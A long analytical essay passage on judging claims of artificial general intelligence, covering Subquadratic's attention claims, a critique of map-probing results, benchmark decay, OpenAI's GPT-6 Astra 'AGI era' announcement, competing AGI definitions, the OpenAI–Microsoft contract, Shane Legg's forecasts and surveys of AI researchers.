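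The saving also applies only to attention. If attention accounts for a tenth of the computing needed to answer a short question, eliminating it entirely would cut the total by only a tenth. The company had said that running one benchmark at 128,000 tokens cost $8 with its model and about $2,600 with Anthropic's best. At that length, attention needed only eight times less computing, so most of the 325-fold difference in cost must have come from elsewhere, perhaps from a smaller model or from comparing one company's costs with another's prices. Dangel's announcement may also contain an error, since it gave the saving in computing as 63%, or about 2.7 times less, but described the method as 52 times faster.

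Subquadratic also hired Appen, a company that evaluates AI models, to test its claims, and Sinanan-Singh and Rabbani (2026) reported the results in *Technical Benchmark Brief*. For the benchmarks, Appen's testers used the model over the internet, without access to its parameters or training data. For the speed tests, according to Appen, they could read the key code and run it beside the standard method. With a million tokens, a single attention layer ran 56 times faster than FlashAttention-2, a widely used program for dense attention. This is good evidence that one component is fast. The evidence that the whole model reads long texts well is weaker, because the test at 12 million tokens only required it to find one planted statement, which it did 49 times out of 50.

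In their technical report, Ramirez and colleagues did not name the model they had started from or explain how the selector works, which they called "outside the scope of this report". They acknowledged that they had run no controlled experiments giving the same training to a different design. It was therefore unclear how much of the accuracy came from their method and how much from the original model or from further training on about a trillion tokens of long documents. Will Depue, an independent researcher who used to work at OpenAI, told The Next Web, in *A startup says it cracked the maths bottleneck holding back AI*, that the company might have built something real and useful, but that the public evidence did not yet show it had solved the attention problem.

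The basic idea has since become more believable, because two groups openly published similar methods in October 2026. Millidge (2026), in *Subquadratic Attention with a Hierarchical Tree-Structured Indexer*, describes a method that summarises groups of earlier tokens, then groups of those summaries, and so on until only a few remain at the top. To find a relevant token, the model starts at the top and follows only the promising branches. If each summary covers ten items, it can find one token among a million in six steps of ten comparisons. Whittington (2026), in *Latent Sparse Attention*, reports a related method that let one attention layer read 10 million tokens 72 times faster than full attention, with similar accuracy. Neither paper shows what method Subquadratic uses, but they make it hard to dismiss the company's claim as impossible.

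On 2 December 2026 Subquadratic released a new model, Savant, that anyone can pay to use. It accepts 4 million tokens rather than the 12 million announced in May. Whedon, now chief executive, said he wanted customers to get used to this size first, according to Dotson (2026), in *Subquadratic releases Savant AI model*. Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026) reports a 575-fold saving in attention at 4 million tokens. In the company's own table, Savant scores higher than Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 on one of the four tests with results for both models, and lower on the other three, which cover finance, programming and science.

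Subquadratic's home page, *SubQ Savant*, lists a price of $0.10 per million input tokens, so filling the model to its limit costs about 40 cents. For perhaps $50, a sceptic can hide facts in a hundred enormous documents, ask questions that require combining several of them, and publish the results. In May, people outside a small group could not have run this test at any price.

### A map of the world in an untrained network

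A result can pass every check and still mean less than people think. In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark gave place names to the LLM Llama-2 and recorded the numbers inside it. They then fitted a linear probe, a simple formula that predicted each place's latitude and longitude from those numbers. The plotted predictions formed a recognisable map. Gurnee and Tegmark announced that LLMs had learned literal maps of the world, and many people on X took this as a sign of real understanding. The two researchers later made their claim more cautious.

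Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, a paper urging researchers to stop making unscientific claims about AGI, set out to show how little such a map proves. They took the same list of places and kept only those in the ten top-ranked football countries. They added random noise to the coordinates, combined them with other facts and many meaningless columns, and fed everything into a small, untrained neural network. A linear probe could still produce a rough map from the network's output, because the output retained enough of the location information in the input.

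The comparison with Llama-2 is imperfect because Altmeyer and colleagues put coordinates into their network, while Gurnee and Tegmark gave Llama-2 only place names. Llama-2 must therefore have learned where the places are during training. Altmeyer and colleagues' experiment still shows that a researcher can draw a map from a system that plainly understands nothing, so the map alone is not evidence of understanding.

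Altmeyer and colleagues took their other examples from economics. They used years of American data on how the interest on government bonds varies with the length of the loan. To these data they applied principal component analysis, a standard way of summarising many columns of numbers in a few. The first two summaries closely followed the average interest rate and the gap between rates on long and short loans, both of which economists care about. Nobody would say the method understands the economy, since it only adds up columns with suitable weights.

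They next tested a language model that other researchers had trained to sort central bankers' sentences by whether they favoured high or low interest rates. On average, a probe on this model predicted inflation better than a simple forecasting formula for most of the measures they tried, though not reliably. A researcher eager for a discovery might have claimed that the model had learned to understand inflation by reading speeches.

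The researchers then tried to prove themselves wrong. They wrote sentences about rising and falling prices and matched them with absurd ones about rising and falling numbers of birds, including one about the danger of drifting into "dovelation". If the model understood inflation, the bird sentences should have had no more effect than random noise. But the probe predicted higher inflation when there were more birds and lower inflation when there were fewer, though the effect was somewhat weaker than with prices. This suggested that the probe was responding to the wording.

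Altmeyer and colleagues argue that people are especially likely to make this kind of mistake with AI. In a 1944 experiment, people who watched simple shapes move described them as characters in a story. In a recent experiment, people did better at a task when they wrongly believed that an AI was helping them. Researchers are also under pressure to publish impressive results, and confirmation bias makes them less likely to ask whether they would have seen the same thing if their theory were false.

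Altmeyer and colleagues propose that, before claiming signs of AGI, researchers should state what a system without general intelligence would do and run a test that could distinguish it from one with general intelligence. Researchers should also discuss their own biases in the paper, define terms such as "intelligence" more precisely, and let outsiders audit how they measure it. Altmeyer and colleagues want research to work more like open-source software development, where people get credit for finding faults and reviewing others' work, and tests are required for acceptance. They also suggest that the research community organise attempts to refute new claims.

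Most of this is sensible, but their default explanation needs the same treatment. They propose assuming, until someone shows otherwise, that an impressive result comes only from an algorithm combining what was already in its training data. But a machine that could do every job a person can would also be an algorithm that had learned from data. To be useful, the sceptic's explanation has to predict something too. Theirs did with the birds, where it predicted that a change of subject would not change the answer much.

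### The limits of checking

Checking a competent, honest claim can take weeks. ARC Prize published its analysis of HRM almost ten weeks after Sapient's paper. It needed a specialist, Konstantin Schürholt of the AI company Ndea, to lead the work, and still ran out of time for one experiment, training a separate model on each puzzle. Some claims take only minutes to reject, such as Prothean's perfect score on 400 tasks that did not exist, but there are still far more claims than people able to check them. ARC Prize chose HRM partly because it was already famous, so an equally good model from an unknown inventor might have waited much longer.

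Benchmarks also become less useful over time. Once most leading models score above 90%, a test no longer distinguishes between them, and public questions end up in training data. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, now lists dozens of tests and labels more than a dozen of them "legacy". The legacy tests include GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench, which Subquadratic used in June, and AA-LCR, on which Savant beat Sonnet 5.5. ARC Prize has released two harder versions of its own benchmark since 2019, and leading companies now compete on the third version.

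Developers can also make a benchmark less informative by relying on it during development. In May, Subquadratic advertised its score on MRCR, a test of finding several pieces of information in a long text. In June, Ramirez and colleagues explained that versions of the model that did best on MRCR often did worse on realistic work, such as analysing contracts, so they had come to rely more on another test. That may well be right, and it is a good reason not to trust a single score. But the company's own staff had marked the realistic work, so outsiders could not tell whether the company had moved away from MRCR because it was a poor test or because its results were inconvenient.

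Secrecy also makes these claims harder to test, because a company with a valuable method has good reason not to publish it. Hiring a firm to read the code, as Subquadratic did, is a reasonable compromise, although the company then pays the firm that tests it. Making the product publicly available reduces the problem, since buyers can measure what the model does without knowing how it works.

A claim is hardest to test when the inventor says that the design will show its advantages only at large scale. HRM and TRM were small enough for ARC Prize to run for a few hundred dollars, well under its limit of $10,000. Someone whose idea needs a thousand times as much computing may be right but unable to supply the evidence that everyone asks for. Small experiments can also mislead. Ramirez and colleagues recount that the Chinese company MiniMax tried mixing standard full attention with forms that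 need less computing. The mixture matched full attention on ordinary benchmarks, but at larger scale it was clearly worse at questions that required several steps of reasoning, so MiniMax went back to full attention.

An inventor in this position can still train the new design and a plain transformer at several small sizes, using the same data and amount of computing for both at each size, and publish both results. If the new design's advantage shrinks as the models grow, there is little reason to pay for a large one. If the advantage holds steady or grows, the inventor can write down a predicted score for a model ten times larger, and a funder can then pay to train it.

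## Are large companies' announcements of AGI any different?

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a model that can use a computer much as a person does, moving between websites, spreadsheets and other programs to finish a job. At a briefing that day Greg Brockman, the company's president, told reporters that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition.

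Brockman was more hesitant than the headlines suggested. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, he had once expected AGI to come in one big moment, but now thought it had come in bits and pieces. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes an account of the briefing in which a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, and Brockman replied that AGI was a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

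Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, was blunter, posting "AGI has arrived" three days after the launch. Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm that had invested in OpenAI, had said much the same in January, eight months before Astra's release. Two of its partners, Pat Grady and Sonya Huang, defined AGI in an essay as "the ability to figure things out" and argued that agents working on long tasks already had that ability.

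ARC Prize, whose puzzles featured prominently in the launch, wrote that it was not claiming Astra was AGI. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he expected people to find trivial things that an eight-year-old could do but Astra could not. Rebecca Johnson, who studies the evaluation and governance of AI at the University of Sydney, objected that OpenAI had moved far too quickly from scores on particular tests to talk of a new era. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast and said declaring it would have no significance. He added that it was "sort of" here, or at least close.

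### Evidence that outsiders can check

Unlike Murray, Goertzel and the young Yudkowsky, OpenAI had a product that strangers could try. It first released Astra to a limited set of organisations, partly because the model is good at breaking into computer systems, and promised it to paying ChatGPT users within days. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists developer prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Anyone who doubts Brockman can give the model their own task and publish the result.

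Specialists can check some of Astra's work regardless of what anyone calls the system. OpenAI published a proof, found with Astra's help, that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart. The best known figure had been 246 for more than a decade, and the mathematician Julia Stadlmann had recently lowered it to 240.

ARC Prize also ran its own tests of Astra on ARC-AGI-3, the third version of its benchmark, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan how to reach it. ARC Prize tried the games on about 500 members of the public, and people can solve all of them. The benchmark measures whether players finish and how many actions they need, because someone who needs few actions has understood the game quickly. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the leading models scored under 1%.

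ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains why Astra got two very different scores, 62.7% and 99.9%. The lower score came from the standard setup, which is the same for every company's model and lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The higher score came from a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, in which Astra also kept its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condensed the record of long games. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra raised the two scores to 70.3% and 100%, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

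Both setups are reasonable. ARC Prize uses a plain one because it makes a model's weaknesses easier to see and comparisons between companies fairer. In July OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* pointed out that commercial developers fit such settings to each model, so the adapted score better reflects what a customer would get. But comparing a score from one setup with a score from the other is a mistake. OpenAI's launch page put Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for its previous model, and The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects that the two models had used different setups. On the standard setup the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, still a very large improvement in two months.

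With the adapted setup, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI could finish the games, but it was wrong about the best models. ARC Prize still would not call Astra AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of life, and ARC Prize had said when it launched them that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

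The Remote Labor Index is closer to a test of whether AI can do a job. It gives AI agents real freelance projects, in fields such as animation and architecture, that clients had paid human professionals to do. Judges decide whether the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) introduced the test and reported that the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra, the model that Brockman associated with the AGI era, therefore fell short of the human professional on about four projects in five.

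These results are far better evidence than any of the small projects had. They show rapid progress on unfamiliar games and paid work, as well as where the models still fail. They don't settle whether the models should be called AGI.

### Three definitions, three answers

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...", a definition that *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) quotes alongside the launch. By this definition, AGI has probably not been achieved as of late 2026. The charter requires AI to do better than people, and even Fable 5.2 matched the professionals on fewer than half of the freelance projects. Epoch AI, a research group, tried six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the group's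 standard for employees. Much paid work, such as nursing and plumbing, is also physical.

The answer is only "probably" no because the charter leaves open whether "most" refers to the number of tasks, the hours people spend on them or the wages they earn. Johnson adds that what counts as economically valuable depends on labour markets, laws and what a society chooses to reward. Suppose AI could do all the work of accountants and none of the work of carers. If accountants got a pay rise, the AI's share of "economically valuable work", measured by wages, would rise even though its abilities had not changed.

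Another common definition requires a system to do any cognitive task that a person can. By this definition the answer is clearly no, because one failure is enough to rule a system out, and there were many in the freelance projects. Mowshowitz described a more ordinary failure in his review of GPT-6.2 Astra. He found that most users' feedback was negative, and wrote that the model solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted. A system could take over nine tenths of office work and still not meet this definition because of a few odd gaps. If "a person" means the best person at each task, no individual could meet it either.

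Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* reaches the opposite conclusion. In August 2025, a year before Astra, the research and advisory firm had defined AGI as software that pursues goals on its own across different fields by learning new skills, working with people and machines, and building software tools. It described four stages, from "competent" to possible superintelligence. Forrester judged that Astra had reached the first stage, because it wrote its own tools while playing unfamiliar games, learned as it played and could clarify a user's goals, though unreliably.

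Forrester deserves credit for publishing its criteria in advance, but it applied them generously. By Forrester's own account, Astra was only just over the threshold for two of the three abilities, and the model lost whatever it had learned when a session ended. The first stage also requires a system to be effective only "within a specific domain and under close supervision". Many people would call such a system a good narrow tool, and it doesn't seem to meet Forrester's general definition, which requires a system to act on its own across different fields.

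Sequoia's definition is even looser. Astra can figure some things out, but so could the General Problem Solver, and Grady and Huang set no minimum level of ability.

### Who chooses the test?

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, proposed a framework in June for judging claims that AGI has arrived. It grades definitions instead of AI systems. Each definition gets a grade of low, partial or high on five questions:

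1. Is there a test whose result competent people would agree on?
2. Does a system have to succeed across a broad range fixed in advance, or on tasks it was not prepared for?
3. Does the definition state whether the system must act on its own?
4. Does it specify the standard for comparison, such as an average adult or an expert?
5. Does the threshold keep its meaning over time, without changes after the results are known?

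| What the definition measures | Clear test | Breadth | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance on chosen tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Economic value, as in OpenAI's charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Levels of ability, as proposed by Google DeepMind | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Results on human psychological tests | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
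| Efficiency at learning new skills, as in ARC-AGI | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

Aguilera Briones does not combine the grades into a total, because that would hide the disagreements they are meant to show. A separate audit covers who wrote the definition, who profits from the verdict, who certifies it, who can check or appeal against it, and who may change the rules. A definition written by an interested party is not necessarily wrong, but people have good reason to be wary of it, as they would be of a safety standard written by the company it regulates.

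The framework's main warning is that if AGI means doing better than people at many cognitive tasks, as in the first row of the table, whoever announces it can choose the tasks. Aguilera Briones tested a typical argument of this kind, that AI systems are AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many individual tasks, and found that only the first definition supported it. The psychological tests also compare systems with a well-educated adult, but require them to match that adult across the whole range of mental abilities. The systems of 2025 had serious gaps, especially in long-term memory.

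Some of the paper's evidence comes from the 2025 ARC-AGI-2 competition and is out of date, because GPT-6.2 Astra has since far surpassed the competition's best score. Aguilera Briones also chose and graded the definitions alone, and acknowledges that other people might grade them differently. A high grade means that people could apply a definition consistently, which is useful in a contract or a law, but not that the definition captures what most people mean by general intelligence.

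OpenAI did not write ARC-AGI-3, whereas Integral AI made up its own test for AGI, so OpenAI's evidence for Astra is stronger in that respect. But OpenAI still chose which results to emphasise. Its launch page also gives scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests. Astra scored 61.2, against 60.9 for OpenAI's previous model and 65.7 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. A reader who saw only these scores would not guess that Astra had begun a new era, since it barely beat OpenAI's previous model and scored below Fable 5.1.

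The Next Web reports that Forlini compared saved copies of the launch page and found that five of the published numbers had changed. The listed rate at which Astra made things up went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%, and Fable 5.1's listed score on a mathematics benchmark fell from 87.8% to 78%. ARC Prize's scores are more useful partly because OpenAI can't edit them.

Sceptics can choose convenient tests too. Gary Marcus, the psychologist who had told the Senate in 2023 that AGI was not close, objected, fairly, that Huang's post offered "no evidence and no definitions". But Forrester points out that Marcus had himself helped to develop a definition of AGI, and that he then moved the argument to ten requirements from a bet he had made. Several of these requirements seem closer to superintelligence than to anything an ordinary person can do.

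### Would it be better to drop the goal?

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should stop using AGI as a goal. It describes six traps that talk of AGI makes worse. A shared word gives the impression that people agree on a goal when they don't. A vague goal leads to bad experiments because nobody can say what result would count as failure. Definitions that look purely technical, such as Legg and Hutter's, depend on unstated choices about which abilities matter. Money, fashion and luck can then determine which definition researchers pursue.

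The fifth trap is "generality debt". A team that says its system is for everything can postpone deciding what it is for, who will use it and how to test it, but somebody has to do that work eventually. The last trap is excluding people and disciplines that might have chosen different goals. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to pursue many specific goals and to let more people help choose them. If the field needs a single aim, they suggest "supporting and benefiting human beings".

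One reply is that this aim is at least as vague as AGI, and people disagree about it even more. Another is that mainstream researchers who turned to specific problems in the 1970s and 1980s produced useful programs that could each do one thing, while OpenAI made AGI its goal and helped to develop models that can write, program and prove theorems. Funders working from a list of specific goals in 2015 would probably have paid for better translation and chess programs, and might have left out the system that now does both jobs and thousands of others.

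That history doesn't prove that the goal was necessary, since the same models might have come from people who only wanted to predict text well. ARC-AGI is a better counterexample. François Chollet began with a definition of general intelligence and turned it into puzzles with right answers, and ARC Prize's expectation about human efficiency was specific enough to be tested, though it turned out to be wrong. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are sceptical of ARC-AGI because it encourages companies to chase scores and headlines, and the Astra launch supports their point about headlines. Their argument is more convincing about announcements than about research. A laboratory can aim at AGI and still say exactly what each experiment tests, but the public learns almost nothing from a company's claim to have reached AGI unless the company also says which definition it means.

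### What now depends on a declaration

For years, a declaration of AGI could have changed who had the right to sell OpenAI's technology. Aguilera Briones reconstructs this history from public reports and the companies' announcements. Under OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft, which began in 2019, OpenAI would make the initial decision that it had reached AGI. The leaked agreement that set the threshold at $100 billion in profit dates from this period.

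In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft announced that Microsoft would keep certain exclusive rights until AGI arrived. OpenAI would still declare when that happened, but a panel of independent experts would have to verify the claim. An outside panel made sense because those rights would end with AGI, so OpenAI had a reason to declare it early and Microsoft had a reason to resist.

If OpenAI had formally declared AGI between October 2025 and April 2026, it would have had to persuade the panel, and Microsoft could have lost its exclusive rights. In April 2026 the companies made Microsoft's licence non-exclusive and stopped tying the remaining payments to technological milestones. They did not say why, or whether the panel still has any role, and it may never assess a claim of AGI. Brockman told reporters in September that AGI was no longer tied to a contractual trigger. By the time he welcomed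 reporters to the AGI era, he did not have to persuade anyone, and no publicly known contract depended on whether he was right.

Claiming AGI could still be worth a lot of money to OpenAI. Information Age reports that the company was worth more than $852 billion and was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Walsh thinks it needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money. Goertzel wanted $25 million to find out whether his design would work. OpenAI already had a working product, so it did not need to claim AGI to show that it could build something, but far more money depended on how investors saw its future.

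Most of the others who commented had interests too. Nvidia sells AI chips, Sequoia owns shares in AI companies, and Forrester ended its post by inviting clients to book a session. ARC Prize makes benchmarks and is already planning the next one, so it would lose some of its purpose if everyone agreed that AGI had arrived. These interests matter less than they did with the small projects, because outsiders can test what the models do. But no test can settle whether the models count as AGI until people agree on a definition, so the interests matter more on that question.

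Governments have the most to lose by leaving the definition to companies. Aguilera Briones is particularly concerned about countries that import most of their AI and adopt foreign definitions with it. If such a country passed a law that took effect when AGI arrived but didn't define the term, a company's announcement could start a dispute over whether the law applied. OpenAI and Microsoft could rewrite their agreement when its terms no longer suited them, but the country would have no say in how a foreign company changed its definition. It could, however, put a specific test in the law and name someone independent to run it.

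## When was it a mistake to dismiss such a claim?

Shane Legg had much in common with the people whose claims came to nothing. He belonged to the AGI community, had once worked for Goertzel, and gave on his blog the year he expected AGI. In 2010 he co-founded DeepMind, which became Google's main AI laboratory. A sceptic who ignored him because of his associates would have missed one of the most successful AI projects of the next decade.

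### Legg's forecast

Legg (2009), in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, wrote that for ten years he had expected roughly human-level AGI in 2025. He still thought 2025 was the most likely year, but he gave some weight to the 2030s, which raised his average estimate to 2028. He now added a range, saying he was 90% confident that AGI would arrive between 2018 and 2036. He also predicted that when it did arrive, sceptics would deny it.

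Legg had plotted the speed of the fastest supercomputers over fifty years and expected them to reach 10^18 calculations a second by 2020. (The first did so on the standard test in 2022.) He had also read that graphics cards sped up the training of deep belief networks, an early kind of neural network with many layers, by about 100 times. He concluded that computing power would probably not hold AGI back, and that the main question was whether anyone could find the right algorithms. Neuroscientists had found that the brain learns partly from rewards, which he took as a hint for AGI designers. Neuroscientists did not understand the cortex, but he guessed that deep belief networks or similar methods would be able to do its job within ten years.

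In 2012 a neural network trained on two graphics cards won the main image-recognition contest by a wide margin, so Legg had been watching the right hardware. Most of the methods he listed turned out not to matter much, and computing power mattered more than he expected, though he had taken its growth seriously. *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020’s* (Wood, 2009) describes a talk in London that Legg ended with a scenario in which promising AGI groups got enormous supercomputers before anyone had worked out how to make AGI safe.

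Carl Shulman, who also studied the future of AI, objected in the comments on Legg's post that equally well-informed people disagreed with his dates. Shulman argued that Legg needed to explain why they were wrong if he was to be 90% confident in a window of 18 years. Legg answered that few people followed both neuroscience and computing. He said those he had asked mostly agreed with him, but admitted that they were probably a biased sample. When Shulman named an expert in both fields who strongly disagreed, Legg replied that he hoped the expert was right.

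Shulman's objection was good, and Legg's range did widen. In a 2011 interview he gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. At the end of that year he also predicted that within eight years he would see an impressive "proto-AGI" that had learned basic vision, hearing, movement and language. The closest candidate is Gato, a single network DeepMind published in 2022 that could play video games, describe pictures, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm, but could not process sound. If Gato counts, it came more than two years later than Legg predicted.

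His main forecast is still unresolved. The year he thought most likely has passed without agreement that AGI has arrived, but his original range extends another ten years. More recently, he gave even odds of "minimal AGI" by 2028, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. He defines this as an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. He expects "full AGI", which could also produce new scientific theories, three to six years later. AI has partly developed in the reverse order, solving famous problems in mathematics while still failing at a lot of ordinary office work.

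I. J. Good pushed his central date back by sixteen years between 1962 and 1970. Legg hardly changed his after 1999, so the time left until it shrank every year, as it should if a forecaster is aiming at a real date. This counts only slightly in Legg's favour, because the time left in Goertzel's countdown to 2016 did too.

Legg also explained why outsiders found it hard to judge the field. Most of the AGI researchers he knew had almost no internet presence, and they left AGI out of their papers for fear that colleagues would call them cranks. He did not read the AGI mailing list, and he thought the people who argued there were a very particular subset. Anyone who judged AGI research by its most visible advocates therefore saw a skewed sample.

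### DeepMind's first £2 million

Legg met Demis Hassabis at University College London, where Hassabis had earned a doctorate in neuroscience. In August 2010 Hassabis spoke at the Singularity Summit near San Francisco. According to Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, Hassabis stalled before saying the word "AGI" in his talk, and he had spent a year trying to get an invitation. He wanted a minute with Peter Thiel, the billionaire who funded the conference. Yudkowsky introduced the founders to Thiel, according to *Book Review*, a blog post about *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind.

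DeepMind raised £2 million, including £1.4 million from Thiel. Google bought the company for $600 million in January 2014, and the early investors earned a 5,000% return. Two years later, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players at the board game Go, about a decade earlier than experts had expected.

DeepMind is the best case for taking a small AGI project seriously, but it does not show that AGI is cheap to build. A *Book review* of the same history on the forum LessWrong reports that the company gradually ran into money trouble, and that Thiel stopped investing in late 2012 because he thought DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream. Hassabis chose Google largely because it could credibly promise enough computing power. In 2017, Hodson writes, DeepMind lost £282 million and spent £200 million on staff alone, many times what Goertzel had wanted for five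 years of work.

### What people made of OpenAI in 2015

OpenAI's founders claimed less than Goertzel or Legg had. They wrote in their launch statement (OpenAI, 2015) that AI might in the extreme case match people on "virtually every intellectual task", but that the field's surprising history made it hard to predict when. They gave no date and did not use the term AGI. Donors had committed $1 billion, of which OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction over the next few years.

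The first reports largely passed over the ambition to build human-level AI. *Elon Musk, Amazon Create Artificial Intelligence Research Center* (Higginbotham, 2015) introduced AI to *Fortune*'s readers as a technology for self-driving cars, facial recognition and online advertising. Three days later, a columnist in Fortune (2015) was not frightened of intelligent machines dominating humankind, and thought history suggested that people eventually harness technology. Neither article treated human-level AI as a serious prospect, though two articles in one magazine are a small sample.

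Sam Altman remembers a more hostile reception. According to the Marketing AI Institute, he told Bloomberg that people were afraid to talk to him in 2014 because he wanted to start an AGI effort, and that it "could ruin your career". In OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025), he wrote that the founders were "extremely misunderstood" and that AGI stopped seeming crazy only after ChatGPT and GPT-4. He has some reason to exaggerate, because early doubts make later success look more impressive. Not everyone can have been afraid, since OpenAI's donors included Thiel and Amazon's cloud business, and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, was an adviser.

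Many leading researchers thought human-level AI was remote. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) quotes Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, who said it was "eons away", and Geoffrey Hinton, who expected it "no sooner than 2070". In 2023 Hinton left Google to warn people about AI. Xconomy's *Artificial Intelligence, Today and in 2035, Still Not Human-Level Smart* reports that Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, said it would not arrive "even in 20 years", a period that still has some years left.

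In October 2014 the MIT researcher Tomaso Poggio said that describing what is in a picture would be among the hardest things for a machine to do, and that it would take at least twenty more years of basic research. The next month Google announced a neural network that wrote captions such as "Two pizzas sitting on top of a stove top". Poggio told The New Yorker that the network only associated objects with words and did not understand what it saw. He added that human intelligence might be the same thing, and that if so, he was wrong. His mistake shows how poorly even a specialist in the subject could judge the speed of the new methods.

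In March 2016 Etzioni polled fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), most of whom had contributed to the field for at least ten years. He asked when they thought we would achieve superintelligence, which he defined as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 of the 193 fellows replied. None chose the next ten years, six chose 10 to 25 years, 54 more than 25 years, and 20 never.

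Etzioni took the results as reassurance. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell disagreed in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, pointing out that he had not asked about danger. Russell, one of the researchers most worried about superintelligence, had himself chosen "more than 25 years". The options also hid much uncertainty, because someone who saw a 30% chance of superintelligence by 2041 would naturally have chosen "more than 25 years", as would someone who saw no chance by then. A late date was therefore not always a dismissal, and the fellows Etzioni surveyed were right about the first ten years. The sceptics were wrong to treat a distant or uncertain date as a reason not to think about the subject.

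### The AAAI survey of March 2025

Nine years later, the AAAI asked a question closer to what the companies were doing. *Future of AI Research* (AAAI, 2025) reported that 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. Of the 475 respondents, 67% were academics and 19% came from companies, as van der Weij noted on LessWrong. More than 60% of all respondents believed that human-like reasoning would need symbolic methods, which use explicit rules and logic, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*.

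Barfield (2025), in *Startups and academics clash*, contrasted the result with the forecasts of Altman and Dario Amodei. Kristian Kersting, a researcher in Darmstadt, thought the companies were talking up AGI because they needed their huge investments to pay off. Sean O hEigeartaigh of Cambridge University suggested that people who are very optimistic about present methods are more likely to take jobs at those companies. If so, a survey that is two-thirds academics would over-represent sceptics, just as surveys of AGI conferences over-represented optimists.

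AI improved very quickly in the twenty months after the survey. The best score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 3% in May 2025 to more than 95%, and AI systems proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. But the best model still did worse than a human professional on most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. These results do not prove the 76% wrong, because those respondents gave no deadline and "unlikely" can mean one chance in three.

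It is also unclear what "current approaches" covered. Companies made models larger, but they also trained them by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, let them use tools and gave them more time to work. Models trained to reason in this way were already on sale in March 2025, so some respondents may have counted the method as current while others considered it new. Most of the 60% who wanted symbolic methods probably meant logic built into the AI itself. They could still point out that the best systems now write programs and check proofs in Lean, both of which rely on explicit rules, but the models learned to use these tools through training.

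Sceptics who thought in early 2025 that existing methods were close to their limit expected scores to level off, but scores kept rising over the twenty months. Sceptics who expected models to master tasks with checkable answers, but to keep struggling when a client's wishes are vague, have done much better so far. TechSpot's *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute is a losing strategy* quotes Russell on an objection that higher scores do not address. He thought it misplaced to invest so much in scaling without a comparable effort to understand what was going on.

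### What the AGI community dismissed

Members of the AGI community made a similar mistake about large companies. In 2007 some of them suspected Google of secretly building an AGI, and Goertzel gave a talk there and asked around. Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, introduced him with a joke. Google co-founder Larry Page had supposedly asked whether the company should be doing something about strong AI, so Norvig entered "human-level intelligence" in the planning software for 2030. He had to alter the program first because its dates did not go that far. Within an hour somebody had added a Macintosh version, due 90 days later.

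Goertzel (2007), in *Is Google Secretly Creating an AGI?*, concluded that Google almost certainly was not. Norvig had jokingly given a date for AGI 23 years away, and Goertzel wondered whether this was just a way of making AGI "somebody else's problem". At the time, Goertzel was telling audiences that AGI could take ten years, but Norvig's date now looks closer than Goertzel's forecast.

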